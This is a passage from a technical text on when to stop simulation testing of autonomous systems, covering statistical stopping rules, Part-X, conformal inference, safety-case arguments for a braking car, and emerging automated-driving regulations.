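A tester who has found many failures may want to know whether more testing would reveal new kinds of failure. If many kinds have appeared only once, others have probably not appeared at all.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, building on wartime work with Alan Turing, that can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If n randomly drawn failures include f₁ kinds seen exactly once, that chance is about f₁/n. If one of the n failures is set aside at random, it is the only example of its kind with probability f₁/n, in which case a tester who had seen only the others would have counted it as new.

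Suppose 200 random failures fall into 15 kinds, six of which appeared once and three twice. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. If the system fails in 1 in 1,000 runs, the tester should expect a new kind about once in 33,000 runs. Anne Chao's 1984 estimate gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Here it is 6²/(2 × 3) = 6.

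When every kind of failure observed has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may remain. A kind that makes up 3% of all failures has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 failures, and several such kinds could exist.

Like the failure-rate bound, the estimate requires failures found by random sampling. A genetic algorithm may produce dozens of near copies of a failure that random sampling would have produced once, which lowers f₁ and makes the search look more complete than it is. A tester can also move the estimate in either direction by changing the clustering settings, because finer clusters produce more kinds of failure seen only once.

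### Stopping when the model predicts no failures

A tester can also stop when a surrogate model predicts that every untested case will pass. Torben and colleagues, whose work on ships came up earlier, use a Gaussian process in this way to test collision avoidance. Their method works as follows:

1. Run some initial test cases and fit a Gaussian process to their scores.
2. Choose the next case where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high, and simulate it.
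3. If the run fails, stop and report the failure.
4. If the model puts every remaining case above zero at the chosen confidence level, stop and report that the system has passed.
5. Otherwise, refit the model and return to step 2.

The method was tested on the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel, which was required to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and follow the collision regulations. In some cases the system passed within a feasible testing time. In others the method found violations that would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force.

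For the braking car, such a rule can stop after three runs. With the obstacle at 50 m and speeds ranging from 10 to 20 m/s, runs at 10, 15 and 20 m/s score +38.75, +28.4 and +15. The earlier kernel, with a length scale of 8 m/s and a prior standard deviation of 20 m, gives a predicted score of +21.3 at 17.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. The 95% interval is about +19.9 to +22.7, and the true score is +22.1. The interval's lower limit stays at about +15 or more over the whole speed range, so the rule would report a pass, which is correct for this car.

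### Part-X

Torben and colleagues' rule ends with a single verdict. Part-X, the competition tool that fits separate models to separate regions, instead reports which regions fail and how large they are. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, developed it because search tools that find no failure leave the tester unable to say what that means. It repeats these steps:

1. In each undecided region, make sure there are enough spread-out runs to fit a Gaussian process, then add ten more by expected improvement.
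2. At many random points in the region, calculate an upper and a lower limit for the score.
3. If even the lowest lower limit is above zero, classify the region as passing. If even the highest upper limit is below zero, classify it as failing.
4. Cut every other region in half along a randomly chosen parameter.
5. Divide 100 further runs among the classified regions, favouring those with a higher predicted chance of failure, and reopen any region whose classification no longer holds.

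Part-X stops when the budget runs out, when it has classified every region, or when the undecided regions are too small to divide further. Step 5 is a useful safeguard because early mistakes can still be corrected. Part-X can also take the runs from another testing tool and determine which regions they are enough to classify, without running more tests.

Pedrielli and colleagues first tested the method on three mathematical functions with two parameters, using 5,000 evaluations each time. The fitted models gave estimates of the failing area within about 1% of those from a large random sample on two functions, and within 4% on the third. Adding up the failing and undecided regions gave much larger areas, up to four times the random-sample estimate on one function.

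They then tested a simplified F-16 whose autopilot must keep it from hitting the ground for 15 seconds. The parameters were the initial roll, pitch and yaw. They ran 50 campaigns of 5,000 runs at each starting altitude, and did the same number of random runs for comparison. The estimated volumes are in millionths.

| Starting altitude | Part-X campaigns with a failure | Random campaigns with a failure | Failing volume, Part-X | Failing volume, random |
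|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | 687 | 679 |
| 2,338 ft | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The volumes are probably absolute volumes in cubic radians. They cannot be shares of the parameter space, because a share of 2.3 in a million would produce fewer than one failure in 250,000 random runs, and at least 15 runs failed at 2,338 feet. Since the units are uncertain, comparisons between rows are safer than the values themselves.

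Part-X found rare failures much more often than random sampling did. Its estimate of the failure volume is less informative when almost no failures remain. The last known failures disappear between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet, yet the estimate hardly changes, so it must come mostly from regions where failure is still possible under the model. The estimate is therefore cautious, and its 95% interval there includes zero. Pedrielli and colleagues leave it to the engineer to decide whether such a volume is tolerable or more runs are needed.

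They also prove limits on how much volume Part-X misclassifies. The proof assumes that the score is smooth within patches, that the kernel's settings are known and that the initial model passes a check on its predictions. For each region with n runs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n

Here p is a probability that comes from the region's model and α is the chosen error level. Even with the most favourable value, p = 1, and α = 0.05, a region with 20 runs gets a probability of only 50%. The proof multiplies the probabilities of all regions, so ten such regions together get 0.1%. With 500 runs in each region, the figure rises to about 72%. The theorem behind this formula also applies to randomly drawn samples, whereas Part-X picks many of its runs by expected improvement. The experiments are therefore better evidence for Part-X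 than the guarantee is.

### Conformal inference

Conformal inference drops the assumption that the score is smooth. It accepts any surrogate, good or bad, and measures how wrong it is on runs that the surrogate has not seen. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply it in this way:

1. Draw random cases from a region and simulate them.
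2. Fit a surrogate to half of the runs.
3. Predict the other half and rank the errors by size.
4. Take the error d at position (m + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, where m is the number of held-out runs.
5. If the surrogate's lowest prediction in the region is above d, call the region safe. If its highest prediction is below −d, call it unsafe. Otherwise, split the region and start again in each part.

With 100 runs, 50 are held out and d is the 49th smallest of their errors. If a new random case is ranked with those 50, its error is equally likely to take any of the 51 places, so the probability that it is no larger than d is at least 49/51, or about 96%. A bad surrogate makes d large and leaves more regions undecided, but the probability bound still holds.

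On a lane-keeping system, Fan and colleagues classified 77.2% of the parameter space as safe and 22.0% as unsafe, leaving 0.8% unknown. They also tested an underpowered car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, using its starting position and speed as the parameters. Cutting regions where a Gaussian process was most uncertain produced 364 regions, while halving them along random parameters produced 457. At 100 runs per region, covering these two parameters with 364 regions takes at least 36,400 runs.

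A safe region in this sense may still contain failures, because the claim is only that at least 95% of random cases in it pass. The 95% is also an average over possible campaigns. With 50 held-out runs, about 28% of campaigns would produce an interval that covers less than 95% of new cases. The method also keeps splitting regions until it can classify them, and choosing which to declare safe after seeing their results favours those with lucky samples.

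There is also a minimum number of runs. Five of Fan and colleagues' results, all on a model of blood glucose, used ten runs per region. With five of the ten held out, step 4 requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. Even if all ten had been held out, they could support at most a 10/11, or 91%, interval, so the stated 95% is not justified for those five results. At least 19 held-out runs are needed for a 95% interval and 999 for a 99.9% interval.

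### A fault between the runs

These rules can miss a narrow fault. Suppose the brakes on the car that passed after three runs fail between 17 and 18 m/s, which is a tenth of the speed range. None of the three runs falls in that interval, so the model's predictions do not change and the tester still stops with a pass.

The error is in the length scale. With a length scale of 1 m/s instead of 8 m/s, the standard deviation at 17.5 m/s would be 20 m and the lower limit about −37 m, so testing would continue. But fitting the length scale to the results does not correct this. The three scores are about 14 times as probable under 8 m/s as under 1 m/s, because the car behaves smoothly at all the points tested so far.

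One option is to set a shortest plausible length scale from knowledge of the software, such as the width of the speed bands in which it switches between control modes. This makes the stopping rule more cautious but requires more runs, because the test cases must be about one length scale apart. If each parameter's range is ten length scales wide, covering one parameter takes roughly ten runs, and covering six together takes about a million.

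The tester can also choose speeds at random. Testing 29 random speeds gives a 95% chance of hitting a fault that covers a tenth of the range. For a fault that covers a thousandth of the range, the same chance requires 2,995 runs. Using a surrogate saves runs because the tester assumes that faults are wider than this, but checking that assumption with random runs takes as many runs as testing without a surrogate.

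Part-X would find this fault because a Latin hypercube of ten initial runs puts one in every 1 m/s slice of the range, including the faulty one. If the fault were only 0.1 m/s wide, the initial runs would have a 10% chance of hitting it. Conformal inference would probably find the 1 m/s fault too. Of 50 random held-out runs, at least two would fall inside it with a probability of about 97%. If the surrogate still predicted passes there, those runs would make d too large for the tester to declare the range safe. Conformal inference would often miss a fault covering 4% of the range, but its claim would remain true because 96% of cases would pass.

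Even with a correct length scale, 95% confidence at each point is much weaker than 95% confidence over the whole range. Suppose a tester runs the simulation at every whole number of metres per second from 10 to 30, and the model gives the car a 95% chance of passing at each of the 20 midpoints between these speeds. If the errors at the midpoints are independent, the chance that the car passes at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and on average it fails at one.

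This is the worst case, because usually few points are so close to the limit and errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated. The simplest correction is to require 99.75% confidence at each of the 20 points, which keeps the total chance of a mistake below 5% but means the lower limit must be 2.81 standard deviations below the prediction instead of 1.64. A less wasteful method is to draw complete curves from the Gaussian process, as in Thompson sampling, and count how many fall below zero anywhere. If 3% do, the model gives a 97% chance that the whole range is safe. Both corrections depend on the kernel being right, so neither would reveal the brake fault.

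### What each rule permits a tester to claim

| Reason for stopping | What it assumes | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 random runs without a failure | Independent draws from the exposure distribution, a number fixed in advance and an unchanged system | The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
| The running product reaches 20 | The same, but the number of runs can stay open | The same, however often the tester checked |
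| A coverage target | The list includes the conditions that matter | Every item on the list appeared in at least one run |
| Few kinds of failure seen only once | Randomly drawn failures and a sensible grouping | The next failure will probably be of a known kind |
| Predicted scores above zero everywhere | Scores as smooth as the kernel implies, and a correction for checking many points | The model gives a high probability that no case fails |
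| Part-X has classified the regions | Scores that are smooth in patches, and correct kernel settings | An estimate of where failures lie and how much volume they fill |
| Conformal inference has classified the regions | Independent random runs in each region, and enough of them held out | On average, at least 95% of random cases in a region classified as safe pass |

A tester can use different stopping rules at different stages. While developers are still fixing faults, an adaptive search can run until its model predicts no more failures or it stops finding new kinds. The developers then freeze the software, and the tester draws 2,995 fresh random cases under a rule written down beforehand. If one fails and the developers change the software, the count starts again. At a minute per run, this last stage takes about two days for a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For 1 in a million, it would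 take almost six years on one machine, so the tester would need thousands of machines or the weighted estimates from importance sampling.

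## Using the results in an assurance argument

Thousands of random runs without a failure support a narrow statement about simulated encounters. Whoever approves the car needs support for the broader statement that it is safe enough where it will drive. An assurance argument sets out how the test results and other evidence lead to that conclusion, and which assumptions they depend on. Car regulators usually call the written version a safety case.

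### Claims, reasons and evidence

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends starting with a top claim about the system, then breaking it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The evidence can include test results, simulations, mathematical proofs and design documents. The people making the argument must also explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim.

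They should also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, and answer each one. Suppose the maker of the braking car claims that its camera detects obstacles at least 50 m ahead. One defeater is that low sun might blind the camera. The maker could answer it by testing the camera in low sun or by excluding the hours of low sun from the operational design domain.

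### An argument for the braking car

Suppose the maker limits the car to dry roads, speeds of 10 to 20 m/s, and places where the camera detects obstacles 50 to 100 m ahead. The top claim is that the car hits a stopped obstacle less than once per million miles. If the car meets such an obstacle once every 1,000 miles, the claim holds only if it crashes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The maker allocates half of this limit to the conditions in the simulation and half to everything the simulation leaves out.

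| Claim | Evidence | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The simulated car crashes in fewer than 1 in 2,000 encounters | 5,990 random runs without a failure | A worse system would have at most a 5% chance of this result | The maker fixed the number of runs beforehand |
| B. The simulator does not hide crashes | On the track, the car stopped at most 6 m closer to the obstacle than predicted | Every simulated run left at least 15 m | The error stays below 15 m in cases not tried on the track |
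| C. The runs match real speeds and distances | Recorded drives | The tester drew the runs from these records | Future traffic resembles the recordings |
| D. Other conditions add fewer than 1 crash in 2,000 encounters | Crash records, hazard analysis, tests of the rain sensor | The maker has estimated the risk from each known condition | The list omits nothing important |
| E. Encounters happen at most once every 1,000 miles | Recorded drives | The maker counted them | The routes stay similar |
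| F. Cars on the road run the tested software | Version records and checksums | A changed file would have a different checksum | The hardware is also the same |

If all six claims hold, the crash rate is below 1/2,000 + 1/2,000 = 1/1,000 per encounter, and therefore below one per million miles.

Claim B relies on distances because pass/fail results from a few dozen track trials are far too little evidence for a rate of 1 in 2,000. But a 15 m margin does not protect against a brake fault in the real car that is missing from the simulator.

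The Department of Defense guidebook warns that overall confidence in such an argument is hard to calculate, especially when parts of it rest on judgement. If each of the six claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. Raising the confidence in claim A to 99% would take 9,209 runs instead of 5,990, but would lower that maximum only to 26%. The maker would do better to put the extra effort into the other five claims.

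### Links that more simulation cannot supply

**Complete scenarios.** Claim D depends on conditions that nobody simulated. On a wet road, the car needs 60 m to stop from 20 m/s. If speeds and distances are spread evenly over the domain, it crashes in about 1.9% of encounters on wet roads. If the car failed to detect that the road was wet in 2.7% of all encounters, the resulting crashes would use up the whole allowance for claim D.

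The maker knows about wet roads, so it can at least estimate the risk from them. Practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* had seen cases where a car's perception partly or entirely missed pedestrians because their clothes blended into the background. A search that varied only the pedestrian's speed and position could run indefinitely without finding this problem.

Hazard analysis can reveal some of these gaps. In one method, systems-theoretic process analysis, experts map who or what controls each part of the system, then ask when giving a command, omitting it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that used this method on a drone flown by a neural network, after the drone had been through the mandatory safety processes. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test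 procedures. One issue was that the handover between the human and the software was sometimes ambiguous, which a search over wind and speed would not have revealed.

**A valid simulator.** Evidence that the simulator is valid has to come from outside it, mainly from track trials and recorded drives, because more runs in the same simulator repeat its errors. The guidebook also advises testers to run the system's actual software in the simulator where practical, which removes one possible difference between the simulated system and the real one.

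An assurance argument needs correct exposure data. Simulation can show how much the result would change if wet roads or short distances were more common, but it can't show how common they are.

Test results apply to the software version that the tester ran. The maker needs version control to show that the same version is in the cars.

### Which results support which claims

A single failure disproves a claim that the car never crashes in its domain. Developers can also use the failure to identify what to fix, but it does not show how often the car would crash in use.

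A mapped boundary supports choosing the domain's limits. The braking car's limit of 20 m/s, for example, is 4.6 m/s below the boundary for an obstacle at 50 m. Claim A needs a failure rate, which the tester can get from random runs or from weighted runs in importance sampling, but not from a count of passes in an adaptive search, however large the count is.

A coverage figure supports a claim about the testing rather than the car, for example, that the tests included every combination of speed band and distance band.

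A search that finds no failures is the hardest result to use. Suppose the maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the software contains a serious fault. If the search finds 90% of such faults, finding no failures lowers that chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If it finds 20% of them, the chance falls only to 44%. The maker therefore needs to know what share of serious faults the search finds to judge how strong the evidence is.

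### Planting faults to measure a search

A tester can check whether the search would find a fault by planting known faults in copies of the software and running the search on each copy. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues compared test suites this way, using 50 faulty versions of a cruise control. On the braking car, the tester could plant the brake fault between 10 and 11 m/s. A search for low scores would probably miss it. If it did, finding no failures in the original software would be weak evidence that the software has no narrow faults at low speed.

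Planting more faults can support a stronger claim about the search. If the search finds all 5 planted faults, the tester can be 95% confident only that it finds at least 55% of faults of that kind. If 20 faults are planted and it finds them all, the figure rises to 86%. Many searches also involve chance, so the tester should repeat each one from different starting points and count how often it succeeds.

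These percentages apply to real faults only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. A fault that disables the brakes completely is much easier to detect than one that delays them by 0.2 s in light rain. Old faults from the developers' records are a good source because people really made them. Someone other than the designer of the search should choose them, so that the designer cannot tune the search to find them.

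Harlan Mills suggested in the early 1970s that planted faults could also help estimate how many real faults remain in ordinary software. If a search finds 6 real faults and 15 of 20 planted ones, or three quarters, there were probably about 8 real faults, of which about 2 remain. This again assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends test interfaces that can inject software faults and alter sensor readings, so that testers can check whether the system copes with a fault. Testers could also use the same interfaces to check whether the search finds a fault they have injected.

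### What standards and regulators ask for

The guidebook, which gives non-binding advice to military programmes, discusses adaptive testing more explicitly than the other official texts. It recommends searching automatically for the boundaries where performance changes and using the results to decide where to run real-world tests. It names three tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Mullins and colleagues developed for unmanned vehicles, and BEAST, whose full name includes "adaptive sampling techniques". It also recommends surrogate models and repeated rounds of testing, and warns testers to check the surrogates for overfitting and bias.

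Three industry standards are less specific. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product but does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in glare. Developers are expected to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO 34502, also published in 2022, sets out a scenario-based process for evaluating automated driving on motorways. Adaptive search is suited to finding unknown hazards, but none of the three standards requires it.

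The new United Nations rules come in two versions with matching technical requirements, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the global technical regulation passed on 24 June 2026 with support from parties including the EU, the United States, China, Japan and the UK. Countries still have to bring the regulation into their own law.

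The other version, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that once the regulation applies, manufacturers will be able to sell a vehicle approved in one participating country in the others without further checks.

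According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, both versions rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests. A June 2026 amendment, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, requires them to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain, which bears directly on claim B.

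The rules on choosing tests are general. Foretellix, which sells testing software, goes through them paragraph by paragraph in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Manufacturers must explain how they generate and select scenarios and must use "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space". An adaptive search could count as such a technique, but so could a well-chosen grid. Manufacturers must also state their coverage metrics and targets, and assessors judge the combined coverage of all three types of testing.

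Foretellix presents this requirement as a major step towards rigorous evidence, though it has a commercial interest in that view. The requirement is useful, but Foretellix notes that metrics and targets will vary between programmes. A manufacturer could therefore reach a high target by choosing an easy metric, so assessors will have to judge the metric as well as the score. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group behind the rules has asked for authority to amend them and maintain a guidance document, with final drafts due by January 2029.

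The EU already has binding rules. Its 2022 regulation let manufacturers register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year under a small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which is in force, lifts that limit first for cars that park themselves, which may drive at no more than 30 km/h.

For self-parking cars, the Commission uses a fixed list of basic scenarios. In one, the tester places the smallest object that the car must detect at up to eight locations, such as behind a curve or at the top of a downward ramp. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios. Because manufacturers know the basic list, they can tune their cars to it. An authority could use an adaptive search to choose the additional scenarios, although the regulation does not mention this.

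In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It does not prescribe how to select simulated tests. In 2025 the government planned to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help prepare the UK for automated vehicles.

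### VeriCAV: from test generation to argument

A British project tried to connect adaptive testing and the safety argument in one system. The University of Leeds' *VeriCAV* lists the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, the traffic-simulation company Aimsun and the innovation centre Connected Places Catapult as partners. The project began in January 2019 with funding from the government agency Innovate UK.

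*Towards a robust verification methodology for CAVs* (McCallion, 2020), a presentation by an engineer at HORIBA MIRA, describes four stages: define, simulate, model and argue. A test generator creates variations of a scenario and runs them. A "test oracle", a program that judges each run automatically, identifies the manoeuvre and its complexity and combines measures such as time to collision, passenger comfort and energy use into a pass or fail. Surrogate models trained on the results help analyse performance, coverage and risk and guide the generation of new scenarios. The test evidence then goes into a structured argument for the product.

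The oracle allows people to supervise far fewer runs, but one mistake can affect every later step. If the oracle wrongly passes late braking in heavy traffic, the surrogate learns to predict that such cases are safe, the generator becomes less likely to test them, and they enter the argument as passes. People therefore need to check a random sample of the oracle's verdicts, including passes.

The Leeds team was responsible for validating the framework by comparing the driving system's responses in simulation and in the real world. It also worked on simulated road users based on models of human behaviour. McCallion's presentation explains the design but gives no results on how many faults the framework found or how well its surrogates predicted them.

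### What practitioners find difficult

In 2026, industry had still not worked out how to use test results to argue that a system is safe. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at an established car company. Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated the questions from 1 to 5.

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
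| How to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete | 4.4 |
| How a system's architecture affects the way to test it | 4.4 |
| How to show that a simulator is credible | 4.2 |
| How to reuse safety evidence after software updates | 3.8 |
| How to argue that testing of automated driving in general is complete | 3.4 |
| Which coverage metrics to use | 3.2 |

An end-to-end system uses one trained model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so testers cannot easily check perception and planning separately. With only five raters, a difference of 0.2 could come from one rater giving one extra point, so the exact order means little.

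The team then searched for research on the two top questions. From 1,389 papers, they selected 17, of which 16 were about generating critical scenarios. The other addressed completeness by sampling plausible variations of recorded situations. The practitioners found that approach highly relevant, but they still did not know what coverage target to set, what level was achievable or how coverage related to safety. Researchers have thus developed many methods for finding failures but very few for arguing that a system is safe when testing finds none.

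The practitioners also objected that many of their scenarios were recordings that their tools could not freely alter, which rules out most adaptive searches. They doubted the realism of some generated scenarios and wanted a common framework for comparing methods. They were more positive about searching for the hardest situations that a car could still handle, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit. Such a search also avoids filling the results with unavoidable crashes.

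### Plans, records and independent testers

A tester who sees the results before choosing the pass/fail rule can often find one that the system passes. The plan should therefore fix the claim, the scoring rule, the exposure distribution and the stopping rule in advance. The plan for an adaptive campaign cannot list the test cases, but it can specify the initial design, the surrogate, the acquisition rule and the budget. The Department of Defense guidebook advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment.

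The plan should also define what counts as an invalid run. Suppose the tester of the braking car makes 6,020 runs, of which 30 end in a simulator error and 5,990 pass. If the tester drops the 30, the remaining passes are exactly enough to support claim A. But if the errors occurred because the car's software froze, they may all be real failures. The failure rate would then be about 0.5%, ten times the limit.

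The tester should record every run, including those that ended in errors or were abandoned, along with its parameter values, random seed, software and simulator versions, and score. For importance sampling, the tester must also record the probability of choosing each case, which is needed to check the weights. An assessor can then repeat any run and see whether the tester left some out.

An independent tester has less reason to choose favourable scenarios. The guidebook recommends that the government own its simulation tools, separately from the developer. However, an independent tester may lack access to the software or its interfaces, so contracts have to secure that access.

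### Testing again after an update

After an update, the old test results come from a different version of the software than the one in the cars. Repeating the whole campaign is the safest response, but developers may release updates faster than testers can repeat it. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest, so that a change to a display, for example, needs only limited testing. Limited testing is enough only if the change cannot affect the safety-critical code. If the display and the brakes share a processor, a slower display program could still delay the brakes.

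A tester can sometimes reuse the old runs to test a new version of the software. This works if the simulator and the software are deterministic, and the tester has stored everything the software received and every command it gave in the 5,990 random runs. The tester feeds the stored inputs to the new version and compares its commands with the stored ones. If they match at every step of a run, the car would move in exactly the same way, so only runs with a different command need a new simulation.

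If all 5,990 cases still pass, the evidence for claim A carries over to the new version, but only if the developers did not use those cases when they wrote the update. If they did, they may have fixed the software only for those cases, so the tester needs new random ones.

Rerunning old failures shows whether a fix works in those exact cases, and testing nearby cases shows whether it has merely moved the failure boundary. A tester can also search directly for differences between versions. *From Research to Practice* describes CoCoMagic, which looks for realistic scenarios where two versions differ most in how far they break rules about expected behaviour. The practitioners involved thought it could support their testing of new versions.

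The guidebook also recommends monitoring systems once they are in use, because many serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. Monitoring can expose a false assumption before it causes a crash. Under claim E, the braking car should meet about 100 stopped obstacles in 100,000 miles. If it meets 160, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the maker has to revise the argument even if the car avoided every obstacle.
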